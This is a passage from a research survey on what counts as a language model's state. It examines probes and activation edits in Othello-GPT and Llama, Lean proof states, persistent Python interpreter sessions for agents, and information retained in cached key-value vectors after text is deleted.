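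It remained puzzling that linear probes did so much worse. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved this by using linear probes to look for "my colour" or "opponent's colour", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. These probes were accurate, and the researchers could control the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors.

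A simplified network shows why the choice matters. Suppose one activation is +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and another is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black whenever the two numbers have the same sign. A linear probe can't detect this because it only takes a weighted sum of the two, but a nonlinear probe can detect it by multiplying them. The colour was decodable, but the network stored it in a form the earlier linear probes couldn't read.

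Garg re-examined these probes and measured how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips. A predictor given only which player placed each disc, and when, was right about 80% of squares. That figure is raised by the empty squares, which are easy to predict. On occupied squares, the predictor was right only 64% of the time.

Garg's linear probe for black and white was right 74% of the time, which is worse than this predictor, so it provides no evidence that the network computes flips. The nonlinear probe reached 89%, closing a little under half of the gap between the simple predictor and perfect accuracy. The linear probe for "my colour" reached 99% and closed 92% of the gap. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did, so these figures may understate what the activations contain. The evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board still holds,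 but it depends on the "my colour" version that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found and much less on the linear probes of 2022.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the explanation that most later research supports, in which the network updates its encoding of the board and then uses it to work out which moves are legal. The network's activations also encode which discs the latest move flipped. Even a model with one layer and one attention head develops a linear encoding of the board, and the encoding is stronger in deeper models. The word "updates" is loose, since these findings are compatible with a network that recomputes each board from the whole list of moves.

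Othello-GPT shows that predicting text can lead a transformer to compute a world state and use it. It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary language models, because Othello-GPT needs the board state for almost every prediction, while a model trained on internet text can predict most words without representing the state of what the text describes, such as the contents of a beaker.

### How a model looks up what a character believes

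Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied much larger models that had learned from ordinary text. Most of their published results concern Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights, but they also analysed a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. They gave the models very simple stories, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

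As it processes the story, the network marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs. At the word "coffee", the network combines the IDs of Carla, the cup and the coffee, so the activations there link the second character and the second object to the second drink. When the network reads the question about Carla and the cup, attention copies their IDs to the last token. The network uses them to find the matching combination in the story and retrieve the ID "second drink". It then uses this ID to retrieve the word "coffee".

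Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The network makes two copies of the same reference information. It stores one copy, the address, next to content that may be useful later, and sends the other, the pointer, to the token where that content will be needed. The pointer produces a query, the address produces a matching key, and attention transfers the content. When a program runs the model with a cache, the model therefore answers the question using the cached keys and values from the story. The claims about computation and content both apply to this cache, since it lets the model continue and also contains an organised description of the situation.

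The best evidence comes from an experiment in which an edit produced an answer that neither unedited run gave. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, so the answer to a question about Carla is "coffee". In a modified story, Carla comes first and has tea, so the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of the modified run into the original run.

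When the researchers copied the activations from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", because the word itself had already reached the last token. When they copied the activations from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", because the activations at that stage contained only the ID "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. Each experiment used 80 cases, and the answer switched to the modified story's drink in all of them.

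The researchers tested the earlier stages in a similar way. They ran the model on the same story with its two sentences in the opposite order, and swapped the activations at the two drinks between the runs. Swapping them in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer with the other drink, as expected if those activations contain the IDs that link a drink to its owner. Swapping them in earlier layers did not, because the activations there still mostly represented the drinks themselves.

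In some of the stories, one character can observe the other. If Carla can see what Bob does, she knows what the bottle contains, and the model has to answer "beer" instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues found that the model uses another lookback for this. The model creates a mark at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of the mark to retrieve information about the observed character.

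Copying activations from a story where Carla can see Bob into one where she can't changed the answer if they came from the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23, or from the question in layers after the 31st. In the layers between, copying either set alone failed, but copying both together worked. We would expect this if the address and the pointer have to match. Prakash and colleagues are less certain what the network retrieves in this case. It seems to be the observed character's ordering ID, but this can't be determined from stories with only two characters.

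They suggest that training would produce lookbacks because a model processes a story before it reaches the question. It would be wasteful to work out the answer to every possible question in advance, but useful to store the facts where later tokens can retrieve them.

The experiments support a more specific claim about use than the one for BART and T5, since the researchers could predict which wrong answer an edit would cause. But the model had answered all 80 cases correctly, so the results don't show what happens when it makes a mistake. The stories also never have anyone refill a container, so the model never has to replace an old fact with a new one, and it could pass every test but still lose track of a cup that someone fills, empties and fills again.

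### Do activations represent the world?

Goldstein and Levinstein use experiments like these to argue that language models represent the world in the sense philosophers use when they discuss minds. They claim that a model's activations, as distinct from its weights and the text it produces, can refer to things and can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about what representation requires, so Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from leading theories and argue that language models meet them all.

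Informational theories require an internal state to carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Probes provide the evidence for this. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required representations to cause behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein cite the edits to Othello-GPT as evidence that a model's representations do. Fodor also required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. For this condition, Goldstein and Levinstein cite Othello-GPT's success on unfamiliar boards and a small network trained on addition problems. The network at first memorised answers and later learned a general method, in which it places numbers on a circle and adds them as one adds hours on a clock.

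Structural theories say that representations must have the same pattern of relations as the things they represent, as a map does. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers showed GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and gave it examples of only some directions, such as north and east. It could also name south and west correctly, which suggests that it had learned how the directions relate to each other. Teleosemantic theories add the remaining condition, that something must have selected the internal states for tracking the world, as evolution selected the states that help toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does this, because it keeps the weights that lead to better predictions. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and changes to weights aren't.

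They find the evidence inconclusive on whether ChatGPT has stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require, so they don't conclude that it has a mind.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the case for representation with an analogy. Someone playing Othello hears calls that nearly always name a legal next move. They then find a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the current position, and conclude that whoever is calling must be keeping track of the game. The experiments with edited activations would correspond to swapping a seed and hearing the calls change.

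The main objection is that a model trained only on text has no connection to the things the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a very intelligent octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate one of the people. When one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it, Bender and Koller argue, the octopus can't understand the message because it has never had contact with anything on the islands.

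Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the connection exists but is indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's activations. They add that representation doesn't always need a direct causal link. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause its reading; a fall in air pressure causes both. A capable enough system might also form hypotheses about what produced the text it receives, though they admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this. Many current models also process images, so the objection wouldn't apply to them in the same form. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus itself.

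These replies work better for cats than for Othello. A program generated Othello-GPT's training games by picking legal moves at random, and nobody played them on a board. The network's activations match a structure defined by the rules and the list of moves, and it is unclear what in the world they would be connected to. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which allows some sequences and forbids others, and that learning them may not be enough for a model of the world. They also concede that matching structure can't by itself determine what a representation is about, because many different things can share the same structure. Othello-GPT has the best evidence from probes and edits, but it is also among the hardest examples in which to say what the activations refer to.

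Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. An AI system's abilities may justify describing it as if it had memory or goals, but whether it has intentionality, in the philosophical sense of being about something, is a separate question.

We can decide what a model's state is without settling that question. The value of b in an interpreter's memory is state because the next command depends on it, whether or not the interpreter refers to anything. Similarly, someone can accept that editing Othello-GPT's activations changes its moves to fit the altered board and still deny that the network represents a board in the philosopher's sense.

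## The view that a tool's state belongs to the system, and whether agents use it

On the third view, the data in a model's tools is part of the state of the whole system. The proof assistant Lean and the Python interpreter make good test cases because each keeps an exact state that a researcher can inspect, edit or delete at any point.

### The proof state in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A Lean proof is usually a list of tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, define the proof state as a set of goals:

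S = {G₁, …, Gₙ}

Each goal has the form h₁, …, hₘ ⊢ g, where g is a conclusion and h₁ to hₘ are the hypotheses available for proving it. A tactic is a function that takes one state and returns the next, and the proof is finished when no goals remain.

Yin and Gao (2025), in *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs*, give the example of proving that `a * b * c = b * (a * c)` for any real numbers a, b and c. Lean reads the left side as `(a * b) * c`. The proof uses two tactics, each beginning with `rw`, for "rewrite".

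| Tactic | Goal after Lean has run it |
|---|---|
| None yet | `a * b * c = b * (a * c)` |
| `rw [mul_comm a b]` | `b * a * c = b * (a * c)` |
| `rw [mul_assoc]` | `b * (a * c) = b * (a * c)`, which is true by definition |

The first tactic replaces `a * b` with `b * a`, and the second moves the brackets. The two sides are then identical, so Lean closes the goal. A model that writes this proof supplies only the left column. Lean computes the right column, and the model receives it only if a program adds Lean's output to the text. Wang and colleagues point out that a written formal proof leaves the intermediate states implicit, so people who use Lean read them in a separate window.

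A tactic's effect depends on the state in which Lean runs it. If the model began with `rw [mul_assoc]`, the goal would become `a * (b * c) = b * (a * c)`. The tactic `rw [mul_comm a b]` would then fail, because the product `a * b` would no longer appear in the goal.

Different histories can also lead to the same proof state, as they can in an automaton. Running `rw [mul_comm b a]` after the first tactic in the table would restore the original goal. A proof attempt containing those two lines has a different text from an attempt that hasn't started, but both are in the same proof state, and the same tactics will work after both.

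A few lines of text can produce a very large proof state. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the theorem sets an upper limit on an expression containing three whole numbers that add up to 12. Three tactics split the proof by the value of each number, which gives up to 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 cases, and a fourth tactic proves them all, so the model never has to list the cases.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) defines the state as the text of the proof so far, rather than as the set of goals. Each new state is that text with one more tactic appended. Levy and colleagues use the same recursion for language models in general. The definition suits Kim and Yun's models, which write a whole proof before Lean checks any of it. By contrast, the simpler version of ReProver, an earlier prover that Yin and Gao describe, receives the current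 goals as a string and returns the next tactic, so the goals take the place of the history.

### Variables in a Python session

Yin and Gao compare Lean to a Python session, in which each command creates or changes variables and so leads to a new state. Whether those variables last depends on how the interpreter is set up. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements. In a persistent session, the interpreter keeps one namespace, its table of names and values, for the whole task, so variables, imported libraries and function definitions survive from one turn to the next. If code fails halfway through, the results of the earlier statements survive too. In a stateless arrangement, the interpreter starts each turn with an empty namespace.

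One of their test tasks asks an agent to find meeting times when Sam, Alice, Jordan and Alex are all free. The user then writes that Alex can't come and asks which additional times become available. In a persistent session, the agent's code can download the four calendars into a variable on the first turn and use three of them on the second. In a stateless setup, the code has to download them again, unless the model printed them earlier and can copy them from the text.

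What the model receives is much less than what the interpreter holds. Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CaveAgent*, write the two as separate processes:

hₜ = LLM(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Sₜ = Exec(cₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

Here h is the text history, x is the new message or tool output, c is the code the model writes, and S is the contents of the namespace. Ran and colleagues call the text side "blind" to the variables by default. If `df` is a large table, the model has to write `print(df.head())` to receive its first few rows. If it prints too much, their system returns an error with an instruction to request a summary instead. The prompt lists the names, types and descriptions of objects that a developer has loaded into the session, so it can show that a table exists without including any of its contents.

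### Where to draw the boundary

Ran and colleagues treat the Python session as the main place where computation happens and state is kept, and the text as a lightweight controller. The definition of a state supports this view if the process is the model together with the interpreter. Suppose an agent's code stores a random number in `a` without printing it. Two sessions could then have identical transcripts but different values of `a`. Running `print(a)` would give different results, so the text alone does not determine what the combined process does next.

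Variables can also change without the agent doing anything. In a simulated town that Ran and colleagues built, several agents share one Python session. When a supervising agent changes the object that represents the weather, the others get the new weather the next time their code reads it, without receiving a message.

The argument against counting the variables as the model's state is that the network receives only tokens. If an experimenter changes a variable and no code prints it or anything that depends on it, the model's next-token probabilities don't change. For the model, a tool's output is an input, like a user's message, and the interpreter is part of the environment. The system view also risks including too much. If a variable is part of the agent's state because the result of the agent's next action depends on it, then so is a customer database or any website the agent visits.

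Both arguments are sound, but they are about different processes. Every state belongs to some process, and an interpreter's variables are part of the combined system's state but not the network's. No fact about the network's internals could determine which process someone ought to study.

A practical way to avoid counting too much as the system's state is to separate the variables an agent creates for its own use from the state of the task, as May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*. Their stateless interpreter deletes the agent's variables after every turn but doesn't undo its progress on the task. A table of intermediate results stored in a variable does the same job as notes in the agent's text, whereas a customer database is what the agent is working on.

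This distinction matters when stopping an agent and resuming it on another computer. Mao and colleagues note that the transcript contains every command, output and error in order, so a program could often rebuild the variables by running the commands again. The variables have to be saved along with the transcript if rerunning the commands would give different values or could do harm, for example by repeating a payment.

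### Provers with and without the goals

Some provers work step by step. The model proposes a tactic, Lean runs it and returns the new goals, and a search program decides which unfinished attempts to continue. Other provers write a complete proof without receiving any intermediate goals. If models make good use of the proof state, the step-by-step provers should have an advantage.

Kim and Yun collected results for both kinds, all from models with 7 billion weights. MiniF2F and ProofNet are two standard sets of formally stated problems.

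| Prover | Method | Search budget per problem | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | Whole proofs | 64 proofs | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | Tree search | 3,200 expansions | 55.0% | 21.5% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | Tree search | 4 × 32 × 600 expansions | 58.5% | not given |
| STP-Lean | Whole proofs | 64 proofs | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| STP-Lean with Kim and Yun's training | Whole proofs | 64 proofs | 59.2% | 19.0% |

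The best whole-proof model did about as well on MiniF2F as the best step-by-step one, so a prover of this size doesn't need to receive the goals to be competitive. The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same model, and the tree search did better there. But the budgets are very different, and an expansion in a search isn't the same amount of work as a complete proof. The search may also have helped by abandoning bad beginnings early, whether or not the model used the goals.

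The last two rows show that a model can benefit from Lean's step-by-step checking without receiving it during a proof. Kim and Yun had Lean mark each tactic in the model's training attempts as valid or invalid, and rewarded the model accordingly. In the tests, the trained model wrote whole proofs without feedback. Whatever it had learned from Lean was in its weights, which don't change during a proof and so aren't part of its state.

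Wang and colleagues have the model write the goals itself. Their system starts from a proof in ordinary mathematical language and produces a sequence of formal proof states that follow the argument. It then looks for tactics that lead from each state to the next. They report a higher success rate than earlier methods with fewer calls to the prover. Until Lean confirms them, these states are the model's own predictions and belong to its written state. The result suggests that explicit goals make tactics easier to find, though the system also rewrites the original proofs and corrects errors, which would help as well.

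In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) tested a more elaborate use of Lean on programming tasks that require a proof of correctness. A system that only repaired failed attempts solved 46.2% of a small pilot set. A second system used the same model but also split tasks into smaller goals, passed on detailed feedback from Lean and revised its proofs. It solved 69.2%. The improvement is large, but because the systems differed in several ways, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

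None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the goals. To do that, researchers would have to run one prover twice with the same search, budget and error messages, and hide the goals in one run. Replacing the goals with those of a different proof would be a better test, because a model that uses them should then propose tactics that fit the other proof.

According to Tan, recent provers combine several methods. Developers use Lean to check proofs automatically during training, and some provers generate many complete proofs and keep the first that passes. Goedel-Prover, for example, tried up to 25,600 candidates for its hardest problems. Other systems return Lean's error messages to the model so that it can try again, or divide a theorem into smaller statements and prove them separately. Seed-Prover 1.5, one of the strongest systems in Tan's survey, solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a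 set of competition and graduate-level problems. Such a high score is no evidence that a model reads the goals at each step, since Lean can help produce one in these other ways.

### Agents that keep or lose their variables

The evidence on Python sessions is better, because May and colleagues changed what happens to the variables while keeping the tasks the same. In their main task, an agent must choose the most valuable set of items it can within a weight limit. The agent learns an item's properties only by inspecting that item, so it needs a record of its inspections. Each task has 40 to 65 items, and the score is the value of the chosen items divided by the best possible value.

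The researchers trained two agents from the same model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 worked examples each. The two sets of examples covered the same tasks, but variables persisted between turns in one set, while the interpreter reset them after every turn in the other. They then tested each agent with both kinds of interpreter on 25 new tasks. They limited tool calls to either 80 per turn, which was usually enough to inspect every item in one turn, or 25, which was not.

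| Interpreter in training | Interpreter in the test | Score with 80 calls per turn | Score with 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Reset | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Reset | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Reset | Reset | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The agent that had learned to rely on variables did much worse when it lost them. With 80 calls per turn, it could rebuild its record every time, and the main drawback was that it used 4.4 times as many tokens. With 25 calls, the limit interrupted the inspections partway, the interpreter deleted the partial record, and the agent started over. It averaged 681 inspections per task but reached only about 26 different items. In 23 of the 25 tasks, it ran out of turns.

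The third row of the table shows that the agent trained with resets scored lower when its variables persisted than when they didn't. An agent therefore does not necessarily benefit from having a persistent store.

May and colleagues next preserved the variables whenever the limit interrupted a turn, without telling the agent. Errors about missing variables after an interruption fell from 6.2 per task to zero, but the score recovered only 17% of the gap (uncertainty range 1% to 36%). When the researchers also told the agent which variables had survived, it restarted after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its score didn't improve. The prompt still described the interpreter as resetting, which may have discouraged the agent from continuing.

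Besides missing variables, the agent had trouble working out which items the task allowed and choosing among them. Most of the loss came at this stage, after the inspections. The items it had inspected were enough for a score of 0.71, but it achieved only 9% of what was possible with them, while the agent with a persistent interpreter achieved 80%.

A second task shows that an agent can refer to a variable without continuing from it. The agent had to find its way through a network of locations, and the researchers let it look up only two per call, so the limit often interrupted it. The agent with surviving variables referred to them in its next piece of code after every interruption, but it restarted its search 98% of the time.

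The prompts and examples specified which kind of interpreter each agent had, so these results don't isolate the effect of persistence. The training examples with resets were about 2.3 times as long as those without, and 117 of the 1,000 appeared to be cut off. Each result comes from one run per task, although the larger loss at 25 calls recurred in a second run and with two other models. All the models were small and trained for a single kind of task, so larger general-purpose models might adapt better to an unfamiliar interpreter.

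Mao and colleagues tested larger models without special training on 240 tasks, such as scheduling and shopping. They compared persistent and stateless sessions in eight pairs of otherwise matching set-ups, four for GPT-5.4 mini and four for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Persistence raised the success rate in all eight, by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, but several differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Persistence also didn't always reduce token use. In the simplest set-up, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 59.1% to 61.3% and its token use from 72,000 to 129,000 per task.

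Persistence had a clearer effect on repeated work. On follow-up questions like the one about Alex, agents in stateless sessions made an average of 27 to 31 calls to outside services, compared with 4 to 8 for agents with the full persistent system. That system also let models look up individual tools' documentation as needed and added notes on past mistakes, but neither feature would explain why an agent no longer had to download the same data twice.

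Other evidence for persistence is harder to interpret. Ran and colleagues compared their system with standard tool calls, in which the model names a tool and its arguments and receives the result as text. Their system did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13.5 percentage points. But its models wrote Python code and the others didn't, so persistence may explain only part of the difference. In a separate test, they checked the variables themselves after agents had managed a simulated home and a bank account for 40 turns each. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 100% right and Qwen3 Coder got 81.3%. This shows that models can keep variables correct over many turns, but not that they would have failed without the variables.

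### Using a variable without reading it

Mao and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that agents use earlier results. They reran every piece of code that GPT-5.4 had written in persistent sessions, this time in an empty namespace, and 61% of the pieces failed because variables, imports or functions were missing. The failure rate was highest, at 67%, for tasks in which a tool had failed temporarily and the agent had to recover. The test counts a missing `import` statement in the same way as a missing table of results, so it overstates how often the code depended on stored data.

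A model can write code that depends on a value it has never received. In the meeting example, the model might write code that searches the stored calendars for common free times and prints only the answer. If an experimenter changed Alice's calendar between the two turns, the answer would change even though the model would write the same code. The combined system uses the calendar's contents, while the model uses only the variable's name.

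Alternatively, the model might have printed all the calendars on the first turn and answered the follow-up from that printout, in which case changing the stored calendar would make no difference. An experimenter can therefore tell whether the model is using the variable or the printed text by changing the variable after the model has printed it. If the answer matches the new value, it came from the variable. If it matches the old value, it came from the earlier output or from something the model derived from that output, such as a prediction of what the code would do.

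The experiments by May and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues delete variables but don't change their values. They show that agents' code often needs a variable to exist. When code computes the whole answer, the answer will reflect an altered value. Experiments would have to test whether this also happens when the model chooses its next step from a mixture of old printouts and new results.

Sometimes the interface between a model and a tool prevents the model from using the tool's state. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Linglong Agent Service*, tested tasks that depend on a running program, such as a debugger, an open database session or an interactive interpreter. When the service started a new process for every command, each of these tasks failed in all four trials. Tasks that could save their results in a file or a database succeeded, and the others succeeded when the terminal stayed open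 between commands. A fixed script chose the commands instead of a model, so the failures show a limit of the interface.

Two of the failures produced no error message, so a model that received only the output would have had no sign that anything was wrong. In one task, a command changed the working folder, but the next command started in the default folder and wrote its file there. In the other, a command wrote an empty file because a setting from the previous step was gone.

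### When the model is wrong about the tool

A tool's printed output describes its state at one moment, and it can become false while remaining in the text. In an example from *StateWise* (2026), an agent has a stored record that a branch (one line of development in a shared project) is unprotected. The branch has since become protected, but the agent relies on its record and forces through a change that overwrites the branch's history. The agent makes this mistake because it uses a stored state. *StateWise* proposes checking such records against the real system before an action, correcting them if necessary, and then having the agent plan again. Blocking the action alone would leave the false record in place for later decisions.

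Current agents handle such changes badly. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested 17 systems on programming tasks in which something changes while the agent is working. In one group of tasks, a tool or session started to follow different rules, so earlier calls were no longer valid. In another, the agent's evidence was out of date, and the agent had to get new evidence before editing anything or declaring the task finished. All 17 systems scored 0% on both groups. On tasks where a process, file lock or other resource changed, 16 systems scored 0% and the best scored 0.6%.

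The same systems scored higher on tasks where the change concerned an implementation by the user, with Kimi-K3 at 63.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60.8%. The scores of zero don't prove that the agents never noticed the changes. In the tasks with changed tools, for example, an agent had to find the new way of working and leave unrelated parts of the session intact, so it could have recognised the problem and still failed.

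Reading the tool's state again before acting would prevent many of these mistakes, but only if the output identifies what the agent is reading. Zhang and Jiang found a case where it didn't. Their script logged in from one computer to another through several steps and then wrote a file. On one route, all eight trials wrote the file on the wrong computer, even though the expected text appeared on the screen, the file had the right contents, and the prompt looked normal. They had added a command to show which computer the script had reached, but the wrong interpreter repeated the command instead of running it. They discovered the error only by checking the computers from outside the session.

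## Whether anything is carried forward that the text does not contain

An interpreter's variables can affect a later step without appearing in the text. Testing whether a network's activations can do this is harder, because in an ordinary transformer the text determines them. Researchers have separated the activations from the text by deleting part of the text but keeping vectors that the network computed while that part was there, or by editing the vectors and leaving the text alone. If the model then behaves differently than it does when given only the remaining text, something other than that text must be the cause.

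### Deleting the reasoning but keeping its summary

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide long chains of thought into blocks and write a short summary after each one. As soon as a summary is complete, the program deletes the keys and values of the block it summarises from the cache. Later tokens can attend only to the problem, the summaries so far and the current block.

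One of their problems is to find the sum of the tenth terms of all whole-number arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and include both 24 and 34. In the first block, the model works out that the difference between neighbouring terms must divide both 20 and 30. The summary lists the possible differences as 1, 2, 5 and 10. The rest of the solution needs only that list to reach the answer, 13 + 22 + 49 + 94 = 178.

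The researchers made the training data by using another language model to help divide 228,000 existing chains of thought into blocks and to summarise each block. Blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. The researchers then trained each model in two stages, first with all the text available and then with finished blocks deleted.

The method reduces accuracy somewhat. On the 2026 AIME, a US competition for strong high-school mathematicians, Qwen3-8B with deletion solved 57.3% of problems, while a copy trained on the same reasoning without summaries solved 64.7%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score with deletion to 64.9%, with a cache a little over half the size of the copy's. The summaries and their cached vectors therefore preserve most of the information needed to solve the problems.

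The network computes a summary's keys and values while the block is still in the cache, so those vectors may contain information about the block that the summary's words leave out.

### Recomputing the cache from the summaries

Kontonis and colleagues tested this by running the same Qwen3-8B model in two ways on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Normally, the program deletes each finished block and keeps the summary's cached vectors. In the other method, which they call restart, the model still writes each summary with the block available, but the program then discards the whole cache and reruns the network on the problem and the summaries. This changes only the summary's keys and values, not its words.

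The model solved 66.1% of the problems with the original cache and 50.8% with the recomputed one. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap of 15 percentage points. The first figure comes from 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems and the second from only eight, but even with eight, or 240 attempts in total, random variation would be about three points.

The same problem and the same summaries lead to different results depending on the cache that goes with them. This rules out the simplest version of the text-only view, which says that the text still available to the model is its whole state.

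The version that Levy and colleagues defend still holds, because they count the full sequence of tokens as the state. Someone who had saved the deleted blocks and knew when the program deleted them could run the network through everything again and get the same cache. But the usual reason for denying that the cache is a state in its own right is that a program can rebuild it from the text it holds. That reason doesn't apply here, because the running program no longer has the deleted blocks.

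It is less certain how much of the 15-point drop comes from lost information. In training, the model always computed a summary's vectors with the block available. After a restart, it had to continue from summary vectors computed without the blocks, which it had not been trained to do. It might have done worse for that reason even if the text of the summaries contained everything it needed. Similarly, the Python agent that May and colleagues trained with persistent variables did much worse when it lost them.

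A fair comparison would need a second model trained with restarts, which might learn to write fuller summaries and rely on their text. Kontonis and colleagues mention earlier systems, such as InftyThink, that train models to continue from text summaries alone, but they did not train such a control. The 15-point loss is therefore the effect of a restart on a model that was not trained for one.

### Planted digits

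Kontonis and colleagues also looked for specific information in the cached vectors. They inserted a random five-digit number into the second block of a real chain of thought and ran the network over the text, deleting blocks as usual. They trained a nonlinear probe to read the digits from the cached vectors of one summary at a time. The table shows how often the probe got a digit right, compared with 10% for guessing.

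| Summary that the probe reads | Were the digits available when the network processed it? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, they came later | 10% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | No, the program had deleted them | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The second summary's words have nothing to do with the number, so the digits must have reached the third summary through the second one's cached vectors, the only path left. The signal is weak, though. If the probe's errors on the five digits were independent, it would recover the whole number from Qwen3-8B's third summary only about once in 740 attempts. Nearly all of the information was in the later layers. In Qwen3-8B, the probe got 10.8% of digits right from the fourth layer and 26.5% from the last.

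A tiny four-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences showed the same pattern. The probe was right 26.2% of the time at the first summary after the deletion and 21.4% at the next, and it was still more accurate than guessing at the seventh. The amount of leakage hardly changed during training, while the network's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the leakage results from the architecture and that models don't have to learn it.

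These digits were decodable, but they were irrelevant to the mathematics, so the task did not require the model to use them. The restart experiment shows that the model uses something in the cached vectors, and the probe shows one thing those vectors can contain. Neither shows that the restarted model failed because it lacked particular intermediate results.

### Answering from a deleted code

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether models use such leftovers. Their prompts introduce a secret code, continue with filler text, and end by asking for the code. The program keeps only the latest 512 positions in the cache. By the time the model has to answer, the program has deleted the code but kept the vectors of later tokens, some of which the network computed while the code was still in the cache. They compared the probabilities the model gave to four possible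 answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

For comparison, they gave the models only the last 512 tokens and computed all the vectors from scratch. When those tokens didn't include the code, the models could only guess, and accuracy fell to about 25%. With the rolling cache, once the code's own entry was no longer accessible, accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5-3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. In a version with a longer introduction to the code, and with the code eight positions further back, Mistral still scored 89% and Glimmer 96%. Llama dropped to 56%, and the Qwen models were close to guessing.

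Information can travel this way because each layer lets a token draw on the 512 latest positions, and those positions may already contain information from earlier ones. With L layers and a window of W positions, the furthest a token's influence can reach is

L(W − 1)

By this formula, a model with 32 layers and a window of 512 can reach back at most 16,352 tokens, but the models' actual reach was well below the maximum. In the hardest test, at least 512 tokens of filler separated the instruction that identified the code from the code itself, and the code had since left the cache too. Glimmer was right 62.9% of the time and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three were close to 25%.

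The objection about untrained conditions is much weaker here. A passage of 512 tokens is an ordinary input. The rolling cache is the less usual condition, at least for the Qwen and Llama models, yet it gave better answers. Mistral and Glimmer have sliding-window layers by design, which may be why they did best. DeLise and Cromelin cannot show how much such leftovers matter in real reasoning, where a model can often work out a lost result again from what remains.

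Models can also learn to rely on the cache much more heavily. *AbridgeKV* (2026) describes a system that compresses each block of reasoning into the cached vectors of learned pause tokens. The remaining text has these tokens where the results used to be, and no written summary. When the system's cache was a quarter of the normal size, it did about as well as R-KV, which keeps a selection of the original entries. At an eighth of the size, it did 3.8 percentage points better, even though R-KV's cache was slightly larger. *AbridgeKV* also reports that models tend to recompute a result after a program has deleted it, which makes their answers longer.

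### Rhymes and intentions

Cached vectors can also contain information about words the model has not yet written. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers found activation patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

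They then weakened both patterns and added one for "green", trying this at each token. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. In 25 other poems, they added a pattern for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. It also wrote the rest of the line to fit. For example, Claude's original second line after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," ended in "night". With the added pattern for "green", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

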